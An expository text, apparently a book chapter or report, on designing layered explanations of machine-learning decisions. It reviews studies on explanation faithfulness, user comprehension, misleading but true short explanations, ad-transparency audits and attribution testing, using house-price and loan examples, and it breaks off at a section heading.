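1. An algorithm looks for the best place to divide the cases in two. It tries possible dividing lines on each input, fits a weighted sum to each side, and keeps the line that gives the smallest combined error. For house prices, this was a living area of 2,500 square feet.
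2. The larger group of cases becomes the typical one and gets the base factors. The smaller group gets the base factors plus an addition to each. In one version, living area was worth $95,000 per thousand square feet in typical houses and $120,000 more, or $215,000, in large ones.
3. The algorithm fits all the factors together and tries to keep as many additions as possible at zero, so that readers have less to learn.

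The loss function, which is the quantity that the algorithm minimises, is:

loss = Σ (explanation's estimate − model's output)² + λ Σ |addition|

The first sum runs over the houses in the training data and measures error, as L does in LIME. The second runs over the additions and is called a sparsity penalty because it pushes many of them to zero or close to it. λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, the two groups effectively get separate rules. As λ grows, the rule for large houses becomes more like the rule for typical houses, until one rule covers every house. The penalty applies only to differences between the two rules, so the base rule can use all its factors without penalty.

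Bo and colleagues tested this on 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington. The model was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), and the explanations used four inputs: bathrooms, living area, building grade and age. The table gives the average gap between the explanation's estimate and the model's prediction.

| Explanation | All houses | Under 2,500 sq ft | 2,500 sq ft or more |
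|---|---|---|---|
| One global rule | $68,400 | $54,300 | $107,000 |
| Base rule plus additions | $53,800 | $41,300 | $87,700 |
| Two separate rules | $48,500 | $35,100 | $85,100 |
| Local explanations | $32,400 | $26,900 | $47,000 |

Linking the two rules widened the average gap between the explanation and the model by $5,300 compared with keeping them separate. Most of this increase came from ordinary houses, probably because the base factors had to shift towards values that also suited large ones. On two smaller datasets, linking made almost no difference. For a model of heart disease risk, the gap was 15.7 percentage points with linked rules and 15.5 with separate rules, against 18.2 for one global rule and 8.9 for local explanations. For a model of cars' fuel economy, the gap was 1.11 miles per gallon with linked rules and 1.08 with separate rules.

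These gaps measure faithfulness to the model, whose predictions were off from actual sale prices by $132,500 on average. When Bo and colleagues trained the base-plus-additions rules directly on sale prices to replace the random forest, the average error rose only to $139,800. For house prices, a designer could therefore use the simple rules as the model and have no gap to explain. The same replacement would work much less well for heart disease, where accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.6%.

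The final user study tested whether people could use the explanations. Each participant saw one of the four types and worked through 30 houses, of which half, on average, were large. For each house, they first estimated the model's price without the explanation's factors, then again with them, and then saw the answer.

When they could see the explanation, people given the global rule missed the model's price by an average of $145,100, compared with $66,000 across the other three groups. This test may have rewarded copying, because the screen showed the explanation's estimate. Copying the base-plus-additions estimate would have given an average error of about $64,500 on an even mix of ordinary and large houses.

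The harder test, without the factors, is better evidence of learning. The global group missed by $270,100 and the other groups by $172,600. On large houses, people who had learned the linked or separate rules also did better than those who had seen local explanations. So the explanations closest to the model did not best prepare people for new, unusual cases.

People made estimates faster with linked rules than with separate ones, but were not clearly more accurate. Those with the global or linked rules took 46.8 seconds per estimate, compared with 55.7 seconds for the others. Memory for most factors did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the linked rules remembered the constant better than those with global or local explanations, but not significantly better than those with separate rules.

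Participants' ratings of helpfulness and ease did not differ significantly between the four types. Someone who chose a design based on these ratings would have missed an average difference of almost $100,000 in how accurately participants could predict the model's output.

Of the people recruited online, 160 passed the screening questions on how to read and use the factors, and 336 failed. The session took a median of 96 minutes, with feedback after every house. The results therefore come from people who could work with a table of multiplications and were willing to practise. The two-thirds failure rate is a strong reason to keep this format out of a short layer for the general public. Participants also saw the additions automatically for large houses, so the study did not test whether people would open them.

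A designer can still borrow the division between typical and unusual cases. A bank could write a standard sentence for ordinary applications and add a line such as "Because you are self-employed, our model gave more weight to changes in your income" when an application falls into a group the model treats differently. The bank would decide when to add the line, since it knows when the standard explanation fails.

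### Showing the remaining gap

Bo and colleagues displayed the explanation's estimate next to the model's prediction, with a sign showing which was larger and the difference as a percentage. Readers can see from this that the explanation is an approximation and how far off it is in that case. An average gap, such as $53,800, can't show the error for a particular house, which may be much larger or smaller. However, all four groups in the study saw this kind of display, so the results don't show whether it changed what people believed.

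A small gap can also mislead readers. One local explanation shown by Bo and colleagues comes within 0.1% of the model's price of $336,000. It starts from a constant of $396,000 and then lowers the price for more bathrooms, more living area and a better grade. These factors may describe how the model behaves among very similar houses, but a reader who took the close match as evidence that they hold generally would conclude that bigger houses are cheaper.

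In the loan example, the two factors in the bank's sentence take the estimate from 20% to 35%, and the actual estimate is 34%. The omitted inputs carry 15 points of attribution, 7 upwards and 8 downwards. These nearly cancel out, so showing only the 1-point gap would suggest that almost nothing was missing. The bank should therefore report the omitted increases and decreases separately: "Other factors raised your risk by 7 points and lowered it by 8. The largest was your income, which lowered it by 5." This takes one more line than a single percentage and gives the applicant a reason to open the next layer.

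Designers also need to distinguish two kinds of gap. The rows missing from the bank's sentence are an omission, which readers can fill by opening the table. The $53,800 in the housing study is an error of imitation, which remains even after readers have seen every factor. Only a different explanation, or the model itself, can remove it. If an interface labels both kinds "other factors", readers may think the missing part is listed beneath even when it isn't.

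### Other methods with several levels

Researchers had built explanations with several levels before Incremental XAI. MAME, by Ramamurthy and colleagues (2020), arranges explanations in a tree, with one for the whole model at the root and explanations of single cases at the leaves. GLocalX, by Setzu and colleagues (2021), merges rules for single cases into progressively more general ones. Both offer intermediate levels of detail that a designer could use as layers. Bo and colleagues object that MAME does nothing to keep neighbouring explanations similar, so a reader who moves down the tree may have to learn each one from scratch.

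*Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) extends the idea of describing small changes from a known explanation. It uses additions for a different group of cases, multipliers for a different prediction task, and conversions for a different set of inputs. In one example, a person who knows the factors for diabetes learns those for heart disease through multipliers. Body mass index counts about the same, age counts 1.6 times as much, and average blood sugar has a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. A penalty pushes the multipliers towards 1, meaning no change.

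The conversions between inputs are the most useful part of the method for layered explanations. A short layer could use height and weight, which lay readers know, while a layer for doctors uses body mass index. The method relates the factors in one layer to those in the other through weighted sums. But body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so the conversion is approximate and adds its own error.

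In a study of the multipliers, 400 people who passed the screening estimated either health risks or air pollution. Those who saw how the factors changed between tasks did better on the second task than those who saw no explanation for it, only the old factors, or a separate new set. They were also better at judging how much each factor had changed. The main accuracy score, though, compared people's answers with the explanation's estimate, not the model's prediction, so it shows that they had learned the explanation. How well they could predict the model also depends on how faithful that explanation was.

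### Whether to cut soundness or completeness

A designer who has to shorten an explanation can give up either completeness or soundness. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues compared these choices in a study of a music recommender. They gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight recommended songs each, with explanations on paper, and asked them after each song why the system had chosen it.

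The real system used 100 decision trees to select songs. The soundest explanation showed a sample of those trees, the middle version replaced them with a single tree, and the least sound version used a single feature, such as loudness. To vary completeness, the researchers changed how many similar listeners they showed and whether they included the system's confidence and an overview of the whole process. They tested four mixes:

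| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding; highest trust overall |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | Scores among the worst; high perceived effort |
| Low | High | Second-best average understanding; the three lowest trust scores |

The score for understanding, from 0 to 10, counted correct statements about the system minus incorrect ones. The highest score was 8.4. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium mix to strike the best balance and the fullest one to overwhelm people, but found the reverse.

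People lost trust in the explanations based on one feature because the simplification was visible. One participant could not understand why the system kept returning to loudness and ignored energy and everything else. People in this group also rated their explanations as incomplete, although they covered as many parts of the system as the fullest version. An unsound statement can therefore damage trust in the accurate material around it. The distrust was justified here, but people might not have noticed a simplification that sounded more natural.

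High soundness also had drawbacks. People with the detailed song explanations looked at the overview of the process an average of 0.8 times each, compared with 1.4 for those with the simplest ones. They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often. A complicated account of one part of a system may therefore draw attention away from the rest, which is a reason to put such detail in a deeper layer. Only two people mentioned the confidence figure, once each.

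With four or five people in each group, one unusually quick participant could change the order of the averages. The study can show that certain reactions occur, and the interviews suggest why, as with the complaint about loudness, but it can't show how common those reactions are or how large the differences would be in another group. It also can't fully separate the effect of completeness from the effect of the kind of information people received. The two most complete versions included an overview of the process, and the score gave credit for describing that process, so people who received those versions may have scored higher partly because the explanation gave them the answer.

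Kulesza and colleagues advised that when users find full explanations too much effort, designers should give up soundness before completeness. A short layer that follows the omission claim gives up completeness instead and stays sound. The study's version of such an explanation did badly, but it was far from short. It gave people several complicated decision trees for each song and left out the overview that might have helped them make sense of the trees. None of the 17 participants was given a brief, true reason with the fuller account underneath.

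## How a short explanation misleads even when each statement is true

In the loan example, the bank's sentence correctly gives missed payments and debts as the main reasons for the refusal. An applicant could still draw four false conclusions: that nothing in their file counted in their favour, that the bank's model always gives these two facts the most weight, that fewer missed payments would have led to approval, and that the result was clear-cut. A designer can look for the cause of each false conclusion before applicants read the sentence.

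If the short layer omits a factor that pulled the other way, applicants will think that nothing counted in their favour. The short layer is one-sided if the largest row it leaves out points in the opposite direction to the factors it names. In the loan table that row is income, at −5, so the bank should add that income counted in the applicant's favour.

Readers can also mistake the reason for one decision for a general rule. Suppose the applicant tells a friend that this bank cares mostly about missed payments. The friend, who has missed none but owes a great deal, applies with confidence and is refused. To check for this risk, the designer can rank the factors for a few hundred other applicants. If missed payments come first for only a third of them, the sentence needs words such as "in your case".

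The sentence also hides uncertainty, since it would read the same for an estimate of 31% as for one of 60%. If a small change to any input would reverse the decision, the short layer should say that the result was close. The explainer's weights can be uncertain too, because LIME uses random variations on the application and can produce different weights each time it runs. The designer can run the explainer several times, and if the named factors change, the bank should not present any one version as settled.

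### Subtracting an attribution and rerunning the model

The loan table doesn't establish that the model would have approved the application without the missed payments, although it seems to. Missed payments contributed 9 points of the 34% estimate, and subtracting them gives 25%, which is below the bank's 30% limit. But whether the model would have approved the application depends on how it combines its inputs, which the table doesn't show.

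Two invented models show the problem. Model A is the weighted sum used earlier, which adds 3 points for each missed payment. Model B adds 3 points for anyone with several missed payments, and another 12 for anyone with several missed payments, heavy debts or both. Suppose the explainer compares the applicant with a single typical applicant, who has one missed payment, ordinary debts and an estimate of 20%.

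In model B, SHAP finds that missed payments raise the estimate by 15 points if it adds them before the debts. If it adds them afterwards, they raise it by only 3, because the debts have already triggered the 12 points. The average is 9. For the debts, the two steps are 12 and 0, which average 6. Model A gives the same attributions, 9 and 6, but the two models respond differently when the application changes:

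| Change to the application | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34%, refused | 34%, refused |
| One missed payment instead of four | 25%, approved | 31%, refused |
| Ordinary debts | 28%, approved | 34%, refused |
| Both changes | 19%, approved | 19%, approved |

Under model A, the applicant's subtraction is correct, and even two fewer missed payments would have been enough. Under model B, neither change is enough alone. The attributions don't show which model the bank uses, so the bank has to run its model on the changed application.

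Running the model with different inputs can produce a counterfactual, which states how the inputs would have to differ for the decision to change. An explanation may mislead if it hints at a remedy that nobody has tested this way. Even a correct counterfactual describes only the model, so the change may be impossible or may not reduce the real risk. Nobody can undo last year's missed payments, and a loan applicant who clears a debt by borrowing from a relative may be approved without being any less likely to default.

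### What people infer from accurate explanations

People draw unsupported conclusions even from fully faithful explanations. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Half saw explanations of a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), and the other half saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models used up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, to predict whether someone had a high risk of a disease. The models are simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could be sure that the explanations were accurate.

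Each person saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them.

| Explanation | What it showed | What it left open | Correct on what it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of the prediction as two measurements vary | How changing them affects one patient's result | Whether these two mattered most | 85% |
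| Bar chart of importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A change that would alter one patient's result | Whether the measurements it mentioned mattered most | 53% |
| The model itself | The full equation or tree | The combined effect of several measurements | 50% |

People did much worse on what the explanations left open. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average. Those who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. With the bar chart and the full model, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't tell.

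Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading, but their evidence for this is limited. Counterfactuals fit the conclusion, because they were hard to understand and misled fewer people. The full model was just as hard to understand, yet people did not recognise its limits significantly better than those of the two charts. Each person also judged only one unanswerable statement per explanation, so the wording of that statement may account for some of the differences. The study is much stronger evidence that people can over-interpret accurate explanations, because every explanation in it was accurate.

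### Pairing explanations that correct each other

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) suggests identifying the mistake that readers are most likely to make and adding a second explanation that corrects it. A disclaimer, such as a note that the explanation applies only to this patient, is an obvious alternative, but the paper objects that any explanation leaves out too much to list.

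In one example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. The attributions show that cholesterol contributed most, so the patient may think lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. If the patient saw only the counterfactual, they might think blood pressure and exercise had mattered most. A patient who sees both explanations can tell which factors drove the prediction and which changes would alter it.

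The second explanation should add something new, at a different level of detail if that helps, without repeating the first. It should also share enough with the first for readers to connect them. The proposal expresses this as a formula:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first. A list of decision rules and a counterfactual share too much, because both describe the input values at which the result changes. A counterfactual and a chart of overall importance share too little, since the counterfactual describes a single case and the chart describes the whole model. The formula is more of a checklist than a measurement, because the proposal gives no procedure for calculating H.

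Nobody has yet tested these pairs on users. For the loan, a pair could be short: "Your missed payments and debts raised your estimated risk the most. With two fewer missed payments, we would have approved the application." The second sentence should be in the short layer, because a reader who is confident in a mistaken reading has little reason to open another layer. Under model B, the second sentence would be false, and the bank would have to write that the applicant needed both fewer missed payments and lower debts.

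### The illusion of explanatory depth

This kind of confidence also occurs outside AI. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and gave themselves lower ratings afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was much weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films.

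People may confuse levels of explanation. Someone who knows that a key lifts the pins in a lock can feel that they understand the lock, even if they don't know why the wrong key won't turn it. A short explanation may have the same effect. "Missed payments raised your risk" describes what one part of the model did, but a reader may think they now understand how the model works.

In 2021, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in AI explanations. They showed people without technical training a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP attributions for individual cases, first in a supervised study with 40 participants and then online with 107. Participants rated their understanding of the model lower after the researchers had tested that understanding. Participants had also tried to work out the model's general behaviour from single cases.

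A designer can borrow this method by asking readers to rate their understanding of the short layer, predict the model's output for a few new applicants, and then rate their understanding again. If the second rating is much lower, the short layer had given them a feeling of understanding that they could not use. A single rating taken straight after reading would miss this.

### Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" notices

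Since 2014, Facebook users have been able to click on an ad to read a very short explanation of why they are seeing it. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues audited these explanations in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They collected 26,173 ads, with their explanations, from 35 people who had installed a browser extension. They also bought ads aimed at these people so that they could compare each explanation with the targeting they had chosen. Of their 135 ad campaigns, 96 reached at least one participant.

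Facebook gave at most one attribute as a definite reason, however many the researchers had used. It chose that attribute by a fixed rule based on the attribute's type and how many users had it, and the rule favoured common attributes. Readers need nearly the opposite, because an attribute shared by 1% of users explains far more about why this person saw the ad than one shared by 90%. Andreou and colleagues point out that an advertiser could hide a sensitive attribute by adding a common one.

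Advertisers could combine attributes to target very narrow groups. In 2017 Facebook's database could pick out 3,100 people in Idaho who had a long-distance partner and were considering a minivan, as a member of the audit team wrote in an article republished by Stuff. If the notice gave only the user's interest in a minivan as a reason, it would be true, but it wouldn't show how narrowly the advertiser had targeted them.

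About three-quarters of the notices also had a second part, which began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and listed age, gender and location. The advertiser had never chosen some of these attributes. The audit classes such notices as misleading but not incorrect, because of the word "may". But hedging is only honest if the writer doesn't know, and Facebook could easily have checked the advertiser's settings, which it already had.

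The 254 notices from the researchers' own ads came from 14 people, too few to estimate how often Facebook's notices misled users. But a few cases are enough to prove that notices could be incomplete or misleading.

The 2018 audit covered only what advertisers had chosen, not how Facebook's own system then matched ads to people, which has since become more important. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now offers advertisers AI tools that find an audience without detailed criteria, so there are fewer criteria to report. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) studied 201 users after this change and found that most notices for plainly local ads mentioned no specifically local criterion.

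The study also tested whether users could act on what they were told. Participants chosen at random asked Facebook to show them less about parenting or weight control. This did not significantly reduce the number of ads on those topics, and the notices did not explain why the ads continued. Castleman and Korolova attribute this to the move to AI targeting. That is plausible, but they have no comparable measurements from before the change, so the ad control may never have worked well.

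The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users "meaningful information" about the main criteria behind each ad. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48,511 notices shown to users in Germany. In a sample from September 2024 to March 2025, almost all reasons on Facebook and Instagram were specific, such as an age range instead of just "your age". On X, 77% of reasons were specific, while 99% of those on YouTube were generic.

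Specific reasons can still be wrong or incomplete, so the researchers also tested the accuracy of YouTube's ad explanations. They created four user profiles with different privacy settings and ran the same 60 searches on each. Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles, with the same campaigns and links. For the profile with personalisation and search history switched on, YouTube gave the search terms as a reason. For the other three, it mentioned only the time of day and general location. The researchers couldn't see YouTube's system, but most likely the search triggered the ad every time and YouTube left this out for three of the profiles.

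### Whether a partly false account can give understanding

Some philosophers argue that even false statements can give understanding. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin defends such statements, which she calls felicitous falsehoods. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the law still helps people understand how pressure depends on temperature and volume. For Michael Strevens, such a falsehood, called an idealisation, is acceptable on the condition that it concerns something that makes no difference to the outcome. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher applies the defence to explainers such as LIME. He argues that a surrogate can be an idealised model of a more complex model, and that people can still learn from it despite its inaccuracies.

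In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects surrogates for such decisions. She argues that an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere, and that one that matched it completely would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of them. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read instead, which she argues is often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful.

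Whether Rudin's remedy works depends on the data. The simple rules that Bo and colleagues tested could replace the complex model for house prices, but not for heart disease. A readable model also doesn't prevent over-interpretation. Xuan and colleagues used only models of the type Rudin recommends, and half of their participants misjudged a statement they could have checked against the model on their screen. A lender that follows Rudin's advice will therefore still need a good short layer, though that layer will be much easier to check.

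The comparison with the gas law is also weak because engineers know that the law fails at high pressure, whereas loan applicants don't know where a surrogate fails. But Strevens's condition can help a designer decide which falsehoods to allow. If each missed payment adds between 2.8 and 3.2 points, saying "about 3 points each" is harmless, because no applicant would act differently on the exact figures. Telling an applicant under model B that their debts alone added 6 points fails the condition, because it could lead them to pay off the debts and apply again, only to be refused again.

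### Explanations that match how people in the field reason

Others think an explanation should give the kind of reason that people in the field would accept, even if the model worked differently. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compares this to training a new loan officer. The supervisor goes through past applications, giving the correct decision and a reason for each, such as "insufficient salary", and the trainee learns to produce both. To train a model the same way, TED merges each decision with its reason into a single label, such as "refuse: insufficient salary", trains an ordinary classifier on the merged labels, and splits its output back into a decision and a reason.

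Experts chose the wording of the reasons, and a regulator can ask for the full list of reasons the system could give. In a test on about 10,000 credit applications, the model gave the expected reason 99.4% of the time, and the accuracy of its decisions rose from 99.2% to 99.6%.

Those figures come from artificial data. No experts had supplied reasons, so the researchers took them from two simple rules. The rules predicted actual repayment with only 72% accuracy, and the researchers changed the recorded outcome wherever it differed from the rules' prediction. More importantly, the 99.4% measures agreement with the reasons in the data, not faithfulness to the model. A model could learn to output "insufficient salary" by relying on the applicant's postcode, if postcode and salary were closely related in the training data. The reason would sound right to a loan officer and would often be true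 of the applicant, but it would not be why the model refused them.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, took a similar approach to fake product reviews. They asked ten people how they recognised fakes, and the answers included missing personal detail, inconsistent stories and exaggerated emotion. They then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its answers in these terms. Each of 166 online shoppers compared ChatGPT's explanations for six reviews with an older display that highlighted the words that most influenced a different classifier. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured ChatGPT's explanations, the averages were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness.

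The shoppers clearly liked these explanations better, but the study did not measure faithfulness. The understandability score was based partly on whether participants thought the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. They had no way of knowing whether it did, and the researchers had not designed the instructions to reproduce the classifier's reasoning. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so persuasive explanations never accompanied a wrong answer. Understandability and satisfaction were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), so the scores probably reflect one general preference more than several separate qualities.

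Naveed and colleagues describe a choice between explanations that are faithful but make no sense to users and explanations that make sense but may not reflect the model. They conclude that a good explanation must meet both standards. It should let people check how the system decided and point to evidence in the review that they can judge for themselves. Their experiment tested only whether people liked the resulting explanations.

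*Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, by Sevastjanova and El-Assady, gives the main argument against relying on what makes sense to users. When an explanation is partial, people fill the gaps with their own beliefs. In Springer and Whittaker's work, for instance, users thought a less transparent version of a mood meter took context into account. The danger is greatest with language models, because people understand text so easily that they assume the model handles it as they do. A faithful explanation can also fail if it contradicts readers' beliefs and they are unwilling to change them. An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when it is convincing, because a sceptical reader doesn't learn anything false from it.

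Sevastjanova and El-Assady therefore ask for explanations that are faithful, complete and adapted to what the reader already believes. No short layer can be complete, so a layered explanation can meet this standard only as a whole, and only for readers who open the deeper layers. For everyone else, the designer has to find out which gaps readers are likely to fill wrongly and fill those in the short layer.

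## Checking the explanation against the model and the wording against the explanation

Whatever a designer adds to the short layer also has to be true. When that layer comes from an attribution table, the table may not match the model, or the sentence may not match the table. To check the table, the bank has to run its model on altered applications. Checking the sentence only requires comparing it with the table, which is much easier and which researchers have largely automated.

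### Changing the inputs and watching the output

The usual test of an explainer is a deletion test, like the one Chen and colleagues ran on loan data. The tester resets the top-ranked inputs one after another and records how quickly the model's output falls. If it falls just as fast when the tester resets inputs in a random order, the ranking is no better than a random one. An insertion test starts from a neutral case and adds the real values back. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a comparison of explainers for image classifiers, still uses these two common tests to measure faithfulness.

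A deletion test checks the order of the attributions but not their size. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed, checks the size too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as an average over many changes to the inputs:

infidelity = average of (change the attributions predict − change in the model's output)²

The two invented loan models from the previous section show what this check can detect. SHAP gives both models the same attributions, +9 for missed payments and +6 for debts, but model B adds 12 of its points only once, whether the applicant has one problem or both.

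| Inputs reset to typical values | Fall that the attributions predict | Fall in model A | Fall in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Debts | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Infidelity over these three changes is 0 for model A and (6² + 6² + 0²) / 3 = 24 for model B. No pair of attributions could give model B a score of 0, because the two numbers would have to be 3 and 0 and also add up to 15. A bank that saw the 24 would know not to use the table to predict what happens when one fact changes.

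The results of both tests depend on what replaces a deleted value. If the bank set income to zero instead of the average, the model might produce a strange estimate simply because no applicant in its training data had zero income. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value, and calls deletion and insertion scores unreliable in their current state. With text, the results also depend on how much is deleted. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such tests can unfairly penalise an explainer whose scores cause more text to be deleted, and proposes a correction.

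Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid strange inputs by training a new model without the top-ranked inputs and measuring how much accuracy it lost. This takes a lot of computation, because each test requires training a new model. The accuracy loss is also an imperfect measure of how much the original model relied on those inputs. If two inputs carry the same information and one is removed, the new model can rely on the other, so its accuracy will barely fall even if the original model depended entirely on the removed input.

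Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum test for explanations, in which they replaced a model's learned parameters with random numbers and checked whether the explanation changed. An explanation that stays the same can't be describing what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting parts of an image, failed this test. Passing it proves little, since an explanation can change and still be wrong. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results lists no result from this test for SHAP or LIME.

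The clearest evidence comes from models whose reasoning the tester already knows. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in training texts, such as a particular word that gave away the answer, confirmed that the trained classifier used them, and then checked whether explainers ranked the planted words near the top. A bank could similarly train a test model to refuse everyone from one invented postcode, then check whether the explainer identifies the postcode as the reason. This would test the explainer on that kind of rule, but not on every rule the real model may have learned.

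Which explainer scores best often depends on the test. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that the top method on one measure often came last on another. A supplier that reports a single faithfulness score may therefore have picked a favourable one.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME explanations across groups of models that fit the same data about equally well. Both methods identified the top factors correctly in most cases, but neither fully captured the direction in which the output moved when a factor changed. That is a serious weakness for a short layer, because a sentence without numbers mainly describes these directions. On a wine quality dataset, LIME named the same top factor for all 27 models and every test case. The models may have agreed, or LIME may have missed the differences between them.

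The bank can avoid some of these problems by testing its own sentence instead of the explainer in general. "We refused your application mainly because of your missed payments and debts" implies that the estimate would have been much lower without them. The bank can replace those two facts with values from real applicants who are otherwise similar, run the model a few hundred times, and see whether the estimate falls.

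### Disagreement between explainers

Two explanation methods often produce different explanations of the same decision. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. As Sarpong and Commey report, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With a correlation that low, two methods could easily give an applicant different main reasons.

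*GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements to how explanation methods divide up an effect that depends on a combination of inputs, such as the 12 points in model B, and how they treat correlated inputs, where even SHAP's own variants differ. It proposes dividing the cases into groups within which combinations or correlations matter less and explaining each group separately, which brings the methods' results closer together.

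Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each method answers a different question. They want authors to state the assumptions behind every attribution. They are right about the mathematics, but an applicant receives one sentence, and somebody has to choose which question that sentence answers. Practitioners often settle disagreements between explanations with improvised rules of thumb, according to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). A bank could do better by deciding in advance what the sentence should tell the applicant and then checking that claim on the model. Agreement between explainers doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, since the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create can distort the results of both.

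Even a single explainer can give different explanations of the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists three sources of randomness: which combinations of inputs SHAP tries, which past cases it uses to fill in the missing values, and the training of the model itself. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that data preparation also matters, because dividing age into different bands changes the importance SHAP assigns to it. A lender worried about accusations of age discrimination could therefore choose bands that make age look less important, so the documentation should record the bands and the reason for them.

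Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these pairs, the models differed on at least one of SHAP's top three factors, and in 8% they shared none. The version of SHAP used for tree-based models gave identical results on ten repeated runs, so the differences didn't come from random sampling. SHAP may have described each model correctly, but a bank still can't reuse old explanations after updating its model, even for applicants whose decisions stay the same.

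### An input that decides the output and scores zero

SHAP can assign zero importance to the one input that determines the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that has two yes-or-no inputs, X and Y. If X is "yes", the output is 1, whatever Y is. If X is "no", the output is 1.5 when Y is "yes" and −0.5 when Y is "no". The average output over the four combinations is 0.75.

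Suppose both inputs are "yes", so the output is 1. SHAP's steps are then:

| Order | Step for X | Step for Y |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 0.75 to 1, or +0.25 | 1 to 1, or 0 |
| Y, then X | 1.25 to 1, or −0.25 | 0.75 to 1.25, or +0.5 |
| Average | 0 | +0.25 |

A writer would wrongly conclude from these attributions that Y raised the output and X made no difference. Changing X raises the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing Y leaves it at 1. X alone guarantees the output, so it is a sufficient reason in the strict sense. In another example, with three inputs, SHAP gives 0 to the input that decides the output and −0.5 to an irrelevant one. Létoffé and colleagues show that the same can happen in models whose output changes smoothly.

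The zero is correct by SHAP's definition, because it is the average of a rise and an equal fall. An expert who knows that definition will understand this, but a lay reader will take zero to mean that the input didn't matter.

These models are built to make SHAP fail, so they prove that the problem can occur but don't show how often. For evidence on real data, Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's top five factors with those from nuSHAP, their own alternative, which gives an input credit only for helping to guarantee the prediction. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking), the average score ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers. They conclude that the tools are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong given the higher scores. The comparison also treats nuSHAP's definition of importance as the right one, so a low score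 shows that the definitions differ but not that SHAP misdescribed the model.

### What a readable model avoids

People can also manipulate explainers. SHAP mixes the applicant's details with those of other people, and LIME changes each input separately, so both test the model on combinations that no real applicant would have. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* notes that Slack and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this to hide a biased model. A dishonest lender could add a filter that detects artificial applications and sends them to a harmless second model, while real applicants go to the biased one. The explanation would then accurately describe only the harmless model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that explainers of this kind can't prevent this. Its remedies include inspecting the model directly and using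 models that people can read.

A readable model can itself be the deeper layer. If the bank's model is a weighted sum, the applicant can see that each missed payment adds 3 points. The bank doesn't have to test an imitation of the model, use random sampling or deal with conflicting results from different explainers. It still has to choose a comparison group and write a true sentence, and a readable model may be too inaccurate for some data, as with heart disease.

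### Comparing the sentence with the table

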